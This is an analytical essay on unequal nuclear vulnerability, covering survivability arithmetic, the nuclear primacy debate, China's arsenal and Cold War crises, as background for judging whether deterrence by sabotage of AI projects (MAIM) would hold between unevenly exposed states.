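# Unequal nuclear vulnerability and what it implies for AI deterrence

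## Unequal vulnerability: the basic terms and the cases

Nuclear deterrence is the effort to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In its best-known form, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other no matter who struck first. Other nuclear rivalries have been much less even. In some, one state could have destroyed most of the other's nuclear weapons before they were launched, and in others, one state could have defeated the other's army without using nuclear weapons. The more vulnerable state still tried to deter the other with the means it had.

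These lopsided cases bear on artificial intelligence because, under a 2025 proposal, states will deter one another from racing to dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. The proposal is easiest to picture with two projects equally open to attack. Suppose instead that one state trains its most advanced systems in a handful of very large data centers at known addresses, while its rival's work is buried, scattered or otherwise hard to find. The rival can threaten sabotage and has much less to fear in return. The nuclear record is probably the closest thing to evidence on whether mutual deterrence would still hold between them, but using it requires defining some terms and identifying exactly what was unequal in each case.

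### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterring a state means keeping it from doing something it might want to do. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 RAND Corporation study, distinguishes this from compelling, which means making a state do something it would rather not do. The two broad ways to deter are by punishment and by denial. Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, traces both terms to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who pointed out around 1960 that deterrence does not have to rest on punishment.

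Deterrence by punishment is a threat to hurt the attacker afterwards, perhaps somewhere far from the fighting, so that even a successful attack would leave the attacker worse off. Deterrence by denial relies on the defender's ability to make the attack fail, which leaves the attacker with nothing to gain. Snyder was thinking of armies that could block an enemy from taking territory. For example, a country practices denial when it fills its border with anti-tank weapons, and punishment when it leaves the border thinly held and threatens to bomb the invader's capital.

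Some theorists consider denial more dependable than punishment because an attacker can roughly count the weapons in its way but has to guess whether the defender would carry out a threat to punish it. *What Deters and Why* quotes Snyder as saying that this second calculation "depends largely on their estimate of our intentions". Most actual strategies mix the two approaches. Both depend on what the potential attacker believes, so a defense does not deter an attacker who has never heard of it or does not take it seriously.

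Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers relied overwhelmingly on the threat of punishment, because neither had a defense that could stop a large missile attack. That threat depends on having weapons left to carry it out. A *first strike* is an attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. The victim's *second-strike force* consists of the weapons that would probably survive a first strike and that the victim could still fire in reply. Submarines at sea are the standard example, but missiles on trucks or in strong, widely spaced silos can serve too. Robert McNamara wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the Soviets were hardening and dispersing the silos for their new SS-11 missiles because they worried about an American first strike.

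Strategists call an attack on weapons rather than cities *counterforce*. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) defines it as a strike to disarm an adversary by destroying its nuclear weapons. Counterforce targets include missile silos, bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts. A first strike is counterforce by definition, but retaliation can be counterforce too, since a state with accurate surviving missiles could aim them at whatever weapons the attacker had kept back.

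McNamara judged whether American forces were adequate by a test he called assured destruction. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a synopsis of his views, describes this as a clear ability to destroy the attacker "as a viable society". He thought American forces were more than adequate for this even after a surprise Soviet attack. When both sides have this ability, the condition is called *mutual assured destruction*, or MAD. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates MAD's restraining effect from the late 1950s. The Soviets may not have had this ability so early, since McNamara found that they were still working to protect their missiles during Johnson's presidency.

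MAD describes a pair of states, so a nuclear-armed state can be in that condition with one rival and not with another. One reason is that forces that offer little protection against a large arsenal may come close to neutralizing a small one. Besides assured destruction, American planners cared about damage limitation, the ability to reduce harm to their own country if deterrence failed. One option in McNamara's memorandum to Johnson was a light addition of damage-limiting forces, which would have given some protection against the likelier kinds of Soviet attack and more complete protection against a small attack from China.

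A state practices *extended deterrence* when it makes threats to protect another country rather than itself. *What Deters and Why* treats this as harder than deterring attacks on oneself, because potential aggressors often convince themselves that a state will abandon a distant friend. American commitments to South Korea are one example, and American support for Taiwan is a more ambiguous one.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

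*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime named after MAD, in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage. That dominance would come from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The sabotage is preventive because it comes before the project succeeds, to stop a rival from becoming far stronger later. On this argument, a state that expects sabotage has a reason not to make the bid.

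Despite the similar names, MAD threatens a population, while MAIM threatens an AI project: its data centers, its chips and the work done with them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) draws a related contrast between a nuclear regime built on retaliation and an AI regime built on pre-emption, in which states disrupt a project once they perceive it as an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked. In Snyder's terms, this is closer to denial than to punishment, because sabotage takes away what the rival hoped to gain. In nuclear terms, it is closer to counterforce than to an attack on cities.

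A nuclear state can bury its missiles and still leave its cities as open to retaliation as before. Under MAIM, a rival threatens to wreck the same AI project it fears, so a state that hides or hardens its project also weakens the threat against it. Nuclear deterrence is mutual because both sides' weapons are well protected, but giving AI projects similar protection would tend to undo MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their AI development in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

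### Four kinds of inequality

A state can be badly off in one respect and comfortable in another, so calling one side of a rivalry "weaker" is too vague. If we confuse the two, our argument about deterrence will usually go wrong.

The inequality most relevant to AI deterrence is in the **survivability of forces**, meaning how much of each side's arsenal would survive a first strike. An arsenal's size is only a rough guide to its survivability, since twenty missiles on submarines may be safer than two hundred bombers parked at a few airfields. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that nuclear deterrence has for decades depended on arsenals being impossible to destroy in a first strike, and that new technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their weapons. If they are right, a state's forces can become less survivable even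 if its arsenal stays the same size.

States can also be unequal in **conventional strength**, meaning non-nuclear forces such as troops, aircraft and ships. India and Pakistan show that this can happen even when two states have roughly equal numbers of warheads. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) cites 2024 figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that put each country's arsenal at a modest 160 to 180 warheads. Yet Pakistan is convinced that its conventional forces are inferior to India's, and it treats nuclear weapons as an equalizer. India, which can deal with most foreseeable threats by conventional means, wants nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear threats.

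States can also differ in **what they know about each other**: how many weapons the rival has, where they are, and how quickly it could fire them. Two states with identical forces would still be unequal in this respect if only one had satellites that could follow the other's missile trucks. An attacker's ignorance can protect the side with fewer weapons, since an attacker that has found nine launchers cannot be certain there is no tenth. But ignorance can also do harm, because a state that cannot tell how much its rival has discovered may act out of fear of a disarming strike that the rival could not carry out.

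Finally, rivals can differ in **what they have at stake**. A state defending its own survival will normally run greater risks than one defending a distant interest. Strategists call this comparison the balance of resolve. Sood's example is the war in Ukraine. Russia has felt much more resolute than the NATO states about bearing the burdens of the war, and has repeatedly invoked the risk of nuclear war to discourage their support for Ukraine. Ukraine, which sees its existence under threat, is the most resolute and has not been deterred, though it is the only party not protected by nuclear weapons.

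Sources differ somewhat on how much deterrence depends on resolve. For Sood, the credibility of deterrence depends on both capability and resolve. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* treats the will to retaliate as a further question, after the more basic one of whether a force can survive and retaliate at all. The two positions are partly compatible. A state cannot retaliate with missiles it has lost, however strong its resolve, but its resolve may affect how much risk of retaliation an opponent will accept.

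The four inequalities also affect one another. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how large numbers of sensors, AI to process their data, and precise conventional weapons could together put mobile nuclear launchers at risk. A state with all three would turn an advantage in knowledge and conventional arms into an advantage in survivability, without using a nuclear weapon. In several rivalries, however, the inequality in stakes favored the state that was behind in weapons, because it had, or at least claimed to have, more to lose.

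### The cases

The table sorts the main cases by these distinctions. A state counts as "exposed" here if its rival could largely destroy its nuclear forces or facilities, or if it faced an enemy with much stronger conventional forces.

| Rivalry | Exposed side | In what respect | Means of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | China | Survivability of its nuclear force; American knowledge of that force; for decades, conventional strength at sea and in the air | A few survivable weapons for retaliation; a much larger arsenal since 2020; a claim to have more at stake over Taiwan |
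| India and Pakistan, before 1998 | Pakistan | Conventional strength | An undeclared nuclear capability; the hope that outside powers would step in during a crisis |
| India and Pakistan, since 1998 | Pakistan | Conventional strength; possibly survivability | A threat to use nuclear weapons first, and early |
| Israel and its neighbors: Israel's position | Israel, above all in its early decades | Conventional numbers and lack of territory to fall back on | Opacity, the refusal to confirm a nuclear capability that others believe it has |
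| Israel and its neighbors: nuclear programs in the region | Iraq and Syria, later Iran | Survivability of nuclear facilities, with no finished weapon to retaliate with | Secrecy; in Iran's case also burial and dispersal |
| United States and North Korea | North Korea | Survivability; conventional strength; American surveillance | Artillery within range of Seoul; mobile missiles; a stake in its own survival |

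Israel takes up two rows because it has been on both sides of unequal vulnerability, as the state outnumbered by its neighbors and as the state that bombed other countries' nuclear facilities. North Korea's artillery is the exception in the right-hand column because it is not nuclear. It makes the population of Seoul a *conventional hostage*, a group of people whom the exposed side can harm with ordinary weapons and whose safety its enemy values.

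The two India–Pakistan rows are useful because much else stayed the same between them. *Posturing for Peace?* (Narang, 2010) distinguishes three postures among regional nuclear powers. A catalytic posture uses the prospect of nuclear weapons to draw in a third party, usually the United States. Assured retaliation relies on a survivable force to answer a nuclear attack. Asymmetric escalation threatens early nuclear use to stop a conventional attack by a stronger enemy. Pakistan moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998, while India kept to assured retaliation throughout, so Narang can come closer than most to isolating the effect of posture.

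The weaker side in an unequal rivalry does not always turn to nuclear weapons to offset its disadvantage. India is weaker than China, and the two have a territorial dispute. By Sood's account, India has responded mainly with deterrence by denial, building up conventional forces along the border, and both governments have kept nuclear rhetoric out of the dispute, even since their 2020 standoff in Ladakh. Sood attributes this restraint to both countries' no-first-use policies and to the fighting being over a remote area that is less vital to China than Taiwan is.

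China is less secure against the United States. Sood notes that the United States has long acknowledged mutual vulnerability with Russia but has never conveyed that it accepts the same condition with China. China therefore has to consider that the United States might try to destroy most of China's nuclear force in a first strike and rely on missile defenses to stop the few surviving weapons.

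## How much of a small arsenal survives a first strike

Chinese planners who fear an American first strike need to estimate how many of their missiles would survive one, and American planners need the same estimate for the opposite reason. Both can start from a short calculation that dates from the Cold War. The calculation is fairly uncontroversial, and most of the published disagreement about first strikes concerns its inputs.

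### One warhead, one silo

A missile silo is a reinforced concrete shaft with a heavy lid, and a warhead has to explode quite close to destroy it. The *lethal radius* (LR) is the distance within which the explosion would wreck the silo. The *circular error probable* (CEP) is the median miss distance, so half of all warheads aimed at a point land within one CEP of it. If the misses follow a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is:

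1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 50 percent, as the definition of the CEP requires. When the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and the chance is about 94 percent.

Accuracy matters a great deal because the formula squares the ratio. Analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculated that a 300-kiloton warhead exploding at ground level would severely damage the hardest type of Russian silo within a radius of 137 meters. With a CEP of 200 meters, the warhead would have a 28 percent chance of destroying the silo. At 100 meters the chance is 73 percent, and at 50 meters it is over 99 percent. Using a bigger bomb helps less, because the blast radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so doubling the radius takes roughly eight times the yield.

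Missiles also fail. If only 80 percent of them work, a single warhead's chance of destroying a silo can't exceed 80 percent, however accurate it is. The usual remedy is to aim several warheads at each silo. If each has a chance p of destroying it, the chance that at least one of n warheads succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.8, two warheads give 96 percent and three give about 99 percent. These figures hold only if the warheads fail independently, which is a reason to take them from different missiles.

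For a missile on a truck, the chance of destroying it is the chance of finding the truck multiplied by the chance of destroying the missile once found. If the attacker finds seven launchers in ten, at least three in ten survive on average, however many warheads it has, because extra warheads can make up for the attacker's unreliable missiles but not for its failure to find a launcher.

### From one silo to a whole force

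Suppose an attack has a 0.9 chance of destroying each of 20 missiles. On average two survive. The chance that none survives is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent, so the victim would keep at least one missile almost nine times out of ten. If the attack instead had a 0.99 chance of destroying each of 320 silos, the number China has built in three new fields, an average of 3.2 missiles would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be only about 4 percent.

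| Missiles | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 320 | 0.90 | 32 | practically zero |
| 320 | 0.99 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 320 | 0.999 | 0.3 | 73% |

These figures are calculated as if each missile's fate were independent of the others', which is unrealistic. Suppose the attack destroys each of the 20 missiles with probability 0.99 if the attacker's intelligence is good and 0.81 if it is poor, and the attacker thinks the two equally likely. The average probability is still 0.9, so two missiles still survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 12 percent to about 42 percent, and the chance that six or more survive rises from about 1 percent to about 8 percent.

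The independence assumption leads defenders to underestimate the risk of losing their whole arsenal and attackers to underestimate the risk of a badly failed strike.

Some causes could affect many missiles at once. If the defender fires its missiles as soon as it detects the attack, all the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive. A shared defect can hurt the defender as much as an early launch helps it. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition on China of a long-running survey called the Nuclear Notebook, describes American intelligence reports from 2024 that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that would not let the missiles launch properly. A missile stuck under such a lid could not be used to retaliate even if every American warhead missed it.

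### The nuclear primacy debate

Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, used a model of this sort to argue that the United States was on the verge of *nuclear primacy*, the ability to destroy all or nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. They tested the claim on Russia, the hardest case because it had the next-largest arsenal. Lieber and Press later noted in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that Cold War analysts had used the same models to show that neither superpower could escape retaliation. By 2006 the inputs had changed, because American weapons had become more accurate and the Russian force had sharply eroded, leaving fewer targets to hit.

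Lieber and Press wrote in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, an article for general readers, that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear arsenals of Russia or China with a first strike. Their simulated attack still destroyed the whole Russian force if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than they had assumed, if the weapons were only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder.

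Those checks vary how well individual weapons perform or how well individual silos hold up, but they keep the assumption that probably matters most, that the attack surprises a force at its normal peacetime alert. Lieber and Press themselves thought that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would still probably fail. Surprise affects many weapons at once, which independent probabilities leave out. A few hours of warning could get many Russian missiles and submarines out of harm's way together.

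Russian commentators considered the thesis illogical, methodologically questionable and irresponsible in its effect on relations with the United States, according to Safranchuk's *Beyond MAD* (2006), and they soon began speculating about why the article had appeared. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), an early response on a website about Russian nuclear forces, conceded that the argument looked convincing at first but pointed out that it claimed the destruction of every Russian strategic launcher. As the table shows, this is much harder than destroying nearly all of them. Blair and Chen's *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006) also disputed the thesis, which covered China's retaliatory forces as well as Russia's.

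Ten years later, Lieber and Press wrote that almost everything they had learned from officials and officers had strengthened their view. They now called the goal they attributed to Washington "strategic primacy" rather than nuclear primacy, because the effort to neutralize enemy arsenals also involved missile defense, anti-submarine warfare, surveillance, cyberattacks and precise conventional weapons. Some critics thought conventional weapons could now neutralize those arsenals on their own. Lieber and Press replied that the most powerful American conventional bomb has the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, against roughly 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon. A nuclear weapon can therefore miss a hardened target by some distance and still destroy it, while a conventional weapon has to hit it directly.

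They also conceded that many countries could make their forces much more survivable, given enough time and motivation. I think this is the most important qualification in the debate, because it means that primacy describes one moment in a competition rather than a lasting condition.

### Finding missiles that move

By 2017 Lieber and Press were emphasizing remote sensing as much as accuracy, as in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief based on their article of that year. Sensing matters most for mobile missiles, and analysts have studied the case of China in the most detail.

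Glaser and Fetter (2016) started from a Chinese force of about 45 missiles able to reach American cities, about 20 in silos and 25 on trucks. They assumed that American intelligence had found all the working silos. An attack with 40 Minuteman missiles, two per silo, would have a 55 to 95 percent chance of destroying all the silo missiles. That wide range corresponds to a fairly small difference in the chance of destroying each silo, from about 97 to 99.7 percent if the silos' fates are independent. If the United States could also spot its own failed missiles and quickly fire replacements, the chance of destroying all the silo missiles would be at least 90 percent.

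The United States could easily destroy a truck-mounted launcher if it had located the launcher and the truck then stayed in place for more than thirty minutes. If all 25 launchers were in that position, 25 weapons might be enough to destroy them. Glaser and Fetter thought that 100 to 300 nuclear warheads might be enough against launchers moving along roads. The United States had that many warheads, so the launchers' survival depended on staying hidden.

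The standard evidence that mobile missile launchers can easily survive air attack comes from the 1991 Gulf War. American aircraft flew roughly 1,000 sorties in six weeks against about 30 Iraqi Scud launchers without one confirmed kill, while Iraq fired 88 missiles. If each sortie had an independent chance of success of even 1 percent, the Americans should have destroyed about ten launchers. Iraqi crews had shortened their launch preparations, kept off the radio and put out decoys, and these measures worked in the same way against nearly every sortie.

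China is far larger than Iraq and has much better air defenses, but Glaser and Fetter also give reasons to expect that its mobile missiles would be easier to hunt than Iraq's Scuds were. The United States had not looked for Scud hiding places before the war, but it has probably spent years studying Chinese ones. A DF-31A, China's main mobile missile at the time, weighs ten times as much as a Scud and travels with a convoy of support vehicles. American forces also found Scud launchers many times but could not fix their position precisely enough to hit them with a conventional weapon. That imprecision would matter much less with a nuclear weapon.

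According to Glaser and Fetter's summary, the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green found that the United States invested heavily in intercepting signals from Soviet mobile missiles during the Cold War, had some success in locating them, and has improved its equipment since. China could respond by sending very short transmissions or relying on land lines.

Glaser and Fetter estimated that radar satellites able to follow Chinese launchers would cost $100 billion or more, and thought that China could defeat them with decoys, mountains, tunnels and jamming. They worried more about small camera satellites, which cost around $100,000 each but work only by day and in clear weather. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. Estimates of the odds of detection therefore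 go out of date as each side adapts.

Glaser and Fetter advised the United States to give up trying to limit the damage that China could do. They set the threshold for useful damage limitation between ten warheads on ten cities and the equivalent of 40 one-megaton warheads, enough to kill about a fifth of the American population. China's missiles carried the equivalent of 45 to 90 such warheads, so in 2016 the United States could still reduce the damage below the upper threshold. More mobile missiles could take that ability away. They also saw little need for it, since American and allied conventional forces could deter a major Chinese attack in East Asia. Pursuing damage limitation would strain relations with China and give both governments reasons to strike early in a crisis.

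### Wu's model and its successor

Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist in nuclear strategy, used a simplified nuclear exchange model in *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) to estimate China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. He concluded that this ability "has been and remains far from assured", and inferred that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. In an earlier talk on the model, Wu (2019) connected this with China's reliance on the taboo against nuclear use and its preference for political control of the weapons over survivability. He also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

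After the fighting of 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a simulation based on Wu's model. In the simulation, an American strike on today's force destroys every Chinese silo missile. Even if China fills its new silo fields over the next decade with missiles that already carry their warheads, no more than two or three survive a strike in 2035. If each missile's survival were independent of the others', an average of two or three survivors would still leave the attacker only about a 5 to 14 percent chance of destroying every silo missile.

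Mobile missiles do very badly in the simulation if the attack catches them at their peacetime bases. More survive on high alert, but a strike in the 2030s still leaves at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. These figures assume that American surveillance keeps improving and that Beijing makes cautious assumptions about the reliability of its warheads. They also depend on Wu's crisis scenario, in which China sends its launchers to underground forward sites and the United States gets several chances to spot them on the way.

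Kristensen and colleagues sound much more confident in China's force. They write that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, because the launchers are in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. This is compatible with the CSIS result for an attack during a crisis, in which 22 launchers survive. The two accounts differ on a surprise attack in peacetime. Kristensen and colleagues consider one unlikely and expect rising tension to give China time to attach its warheads, while CSIS calculates what would happen without that time.

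They also differ over tunnels, since CSIS points out that the United States has shown it can attack deeply buried sites or block access to them. "Impossible" is a strong word for a judgment made without a published calculation. But the number of surviving launchers in the CSIS model depends heavily on its detection probabilities, which are estimates about secret capabilities.

CSIS does not regard the result as a reason to attack. A strike on China would use too many warheads if the United States had to keep half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. Conventional missiles could hit some of the targets instead, but they cannot reach the silo fields deep inside China, and a war might already have depleted the missile supply.

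### The attacks on Russian bombers and Iranian launchers

Two operations in June 2025 provide more recent evidence than the Scud hunt. In Operation Spider Web, which took 18 months to plan, Ukraine hid small drones in cargo trucks, drove them into Russia and launched them at airfields. CSIS counts 40 aircraft successfully targeted and cites estimates that Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. In Operation Rising Lion, Israel combined air strikes with agents and drones smuggled into Iran. Israel claims it destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, while later waves contained only tens.

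The Iranian case weakens the lesson many people drew from 1991, because it shows that an attacker with years of intelligence work, agents on the ground and control of the air can find and destroy mobile launchers in useful numbers. Spider Web shows that cheap weapons can severely damage expensive aircraft parked in the open, and that the attack can come from a direction the defender isn't watching.

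Neither operation came close to disarming its target. Russia's bombers are only one part of its nuclear force, and Ukraine did not attack the silos or submarines. By Israel's own figures, two-thirds of Iran's launchers survived, and Iran kept firing while Israel hunted them. That is a success against conventional missiles, because each destroyed launcher reduces the damage, but if the missiles had been nuclear, the first wave of retaliation might have been all that mattered. CSIS also notes that the United States could not count on controlling the air over China, which it would need for aircraft and drones to wait overhead until a launcher appeared.

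### Conditions for survival

A larger force is harder to destroy completely because the attacker's probabilities of destroying each missile multiply. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 20 missiles in a small force, an attacker needs a success rate of about 99.5 percent against each one. For 320 missiles, it needs about 99.97 percent. It also needs enough warheads, and assigning two to each of 320 silos takes 640.

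Concealment can protect a force even when the attacker knows where the launchers are. Private analysts found China's silo fields in commercial satellite pictures. The Pentagon believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 of the silos, but Kristensen and colleagues could not find signs of widespread loading in commercial pictures. An attacker that cannot tell full silos from empty ones has to aim at all of them. Trucks and submarines also need to hide their location, and China's current submarines are so noisy that CSIS doubts they would survive, as do Glaser and Fetter.

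The defender also needs warning time and must be willing to act on it. China keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it would have to bring them together in a crisis. American intelligence might see this and take it as preparation for an attack. Moving early could therefore make the crisis worse, but waiting could leave the missiles at their bases when American warheads arrive. Glaser and Fetter describe this dilemma.

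*Launch on warning* means firing missiles after an incoming attack is detected but before it lands. This would save silo missiles that could not survive a hit, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. Kristensen and colleagues describe a 2021 Chinese exercise in which a battalion was told that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch. They do not treat this as proof that China has adopted the policy, and it is unclear from the report of the exercise whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

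Finally, survival depends partly on whether the attacker trusts its plan enough to try it. No state has ever attempted to destroy a nuclear rival's whole arsenal. The attacker can test its missiles one at a time, but it cannot rehearse hundreds of them arriving together against an enemy that may have just moved its launchers. Wu argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China's deterrent rests on this "first strike uncertainty", meaning the other side's doubt that a disarming strike would completely succeed, and that this doubt must be great enough to deter an attack.

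## Whether a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter

The most optimistic view is that almost any doubt about escaping retaliation will deter an attacker. McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, came close to saying this in his 1969 essay "To Cap the Volcano". He thought that strategists wrote too easily about acceptable losses, and that any real political leader would consider it a catastrophic blunder to bring even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities. In "The Bishops and the Bomb", published in The New York Review of Books in June 1983, he called this restraint *existential deterrence*. He argued that usable nuclear weapons deter merely by existing, whatever strategy either government has announced, because no attacker can be sure of escaping retaliation.

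Bundy had in mind the superpowers, whose large forces could still retaliate after the heaviest surprise attack. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) extended the argument to much smaller arsenals in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, claiming that even a weak state with a handful of bombs could deter a strong one.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument has four premises:

1. Losing even one or two cities would cost a government more than it could gain from almost any attack.
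2. An attacker can't be sure of destroying every weapon. It would have to know how many there are, where they are, and that nobody will move or fire them before the attack lands.
3. An attacker can't be sure that its victim would decline to retaliate with whatever survived.
4. Leaders understand all this and don't like gambling with their own cities.

The victim's willingness to retaliate is probably the easiest of these to question. Once the attack has happened, destroying an enemy city gains the victim nothing and may provoke more nuclear strikes. Waltz grants that retaliation might then be irrational. But an attacker who relied on this would risk its cities on the assumption that the victim's leaders would stay rational just after a nuclear attack. Waltz thinks the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

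Let G be what the attacker gains by attacking instead of waiting, L its loss if one of its cities is destroyed, and p the chance that retaliation destroys one. The argument is that the attacker holds back when its expected loss, p × L, is greater than G. If L is 50 times G, any p above 2 percent should deter the attack.

A 2 percent risk of losing a city is a very low threshold for deterrence. Suppose an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles. There is then about an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. Even if there is only a one-in-four chance that the victim's leaders would then order retaliation and that it would destroy a city, the overall risk is about 4.5 percent, more than twice the break-even point. To reduce that risk to 2 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.6 percent chance of destroying each missile.

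Waltz applied this reasoning to China and the Soviet Union. He cited a 1979 study, published under the pseudonym Justin Galen, which estimated that the Soviets had almost certainly located virtually every Chinese missile, aircraft and weapons store. Galen took this as a reason to doubt China's deterrent. Waltz thought Soviet leaders would still be deterred if the few weapons they had not located could destroy Vladivostok or Novosibirsk, and perhaps Moscow.

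He also rejected McNamara's much higher standard, that the United States be able to destroy a fifth to a fourth of the Soviet population and half to two-thirds of Soviet industry. The ability to destroy a hundred cities adds little deterrence if losing one would already outweigh what the attacker stands to gain.

However, nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one. Waltz expects this uncertainty to make leaders cautious, but the rule itself doesn't guarantee caution, because an overconfident attacker could estimate the risk at zero and attack.

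### When waiting seems more dangerous

Under the rule, a small chance of retaliation is much less likely to deter an attacker who is afraid. G measures the advantage of attacking over not attacking, so it grows when not attacking seems dangerous.

Suppose the weaker state has ten missiles and could destroy ten cities if it fired first, but would have at most one missile left if its rival struck first. Suppose also that losing a city counts as 50 units and the ordinary gain from an attack as 1. If the stronger state's leaders have no fear of being attacked, a 2 percent chance of losing one city in retaliation is enough to cancel that gain. If they see a 2 percent chance that the weaker state is about to fire, waiting carries an expected loss of 10 units. Attacking is then worth 11 units, and the chance of retaliation needed to deter it rises to 22 percent. If they see a 10 percent chance that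 the weaker state is about to fire, attacking is worth 51 units, and even the certain loss of one city would not deter them.

A small, vulnerable arsenal can be more provocative than a small, well-protected one. Suppose a state sees a 10 percent risk that a rival will fire ten missiles and destroy ten of its cities. If all ten missiles would survive a first strike, attacking would make the loss of those cities almost certain. The state's fear becomes dangerous when striking first would greatly reduce the damage it expects to suffer.

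Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who thought deterrence was much harder to maintain than most people assumed, imagined Soviet leaders in roughly this position. A disastrous war, the loss of satellite states or a spreading revolt might convince them that holding back was riskier than attacking. Waltz objected that Wohlstetter had not explained how a nuclear attack on a stronger enemy would save a collapsing regime. That is a good answer to the case of revolt, but Wohlstetter had also listed fear of an American attack. Waltz conceded that it would not be silly to think such fear might lead the Soviets to strike first. He relied on other states to avoid frightening a nuclear power already in trouble. That may be good advice, but it makes the safety of a small arsenal depend on everyone following it.

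### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. By McNamara's later count, the Americans had about 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviets about 300. If a large numerical advantage were enough to remove the fear of retaliation, the Kennedy administration should not have been afraid.

One option was to bomb the missile sites with conventional weapons. According to Waltz, the air force's Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the missiles but would not guarantee all of them. Kennedy chose a naval blockade first, while preparing for an air attack and an invasion. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

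Kennedy's decision not to bomb the missile sites in Cuba fits Waltz's argument well, since an air strike might have missed 10 percent of the missiles. But Kennedy had other reasons to hesitate. Bombing the sites would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have led Moscow to move against West Berlin, so we can't tell from his choice how much weight he gave to the chance that a missile would survive.

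In 1982 Bundy, McNamara and four other former officials wrote that American nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor in the Cuban missile crisis, because nuclear war would have been a catastrophe for both sides. They had taken part in the crisis, but they were writing twenty years later, and Bundy had built a theory on the same idea. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined the records in a 1985 article, found no sign that Kennedy's advisers had counted warheads and taken a tough line on that basis. But he thought the imbalance had strongly influenced the Soviets, who seemed anxious to avoid provoking an American attack.

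If Trachtenberg is right, a small chance of retaliation restrained the United States, but the Soviet Union still had more to fear and acted more cautiously. American conventional superiority around Cuba may also explain some of that caution, since Khrushchev would have had trouble defending the island even if neither side had nuclear weapons.

### The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969

The border conflict between China and the Soviet Union is a harder test because China's arsenal was tiny. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. A capable opponent could have destroyed them all in a first strike.

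On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) concludes from Chinese and Russian sources that nuclear weapons appear to have had little influence on the decision to attack. Mao Zedong wanted to show resolve after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and a Soviet military buildup along the border. Moscow saw the ambush as aggression, and the two armies fought again on the island on March 15.

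The Soviets then combined offers to negotiate with nuclear threats. China dismissed the early threats, which came through newspapers and radio. In June Soviet bombers moved to Mongolia and Siberia and practiced attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities. On August 18 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed those facilities. American officials had raised the same idea with Moscow in the early 1960s.

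On August 27 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to such an attack. Beijing now took the threat seriously. It ordered people to dig air-raid shelters, mobilized the border provinces and, in September, agreed to a meeting after rebuffing Soviet proposals for months.

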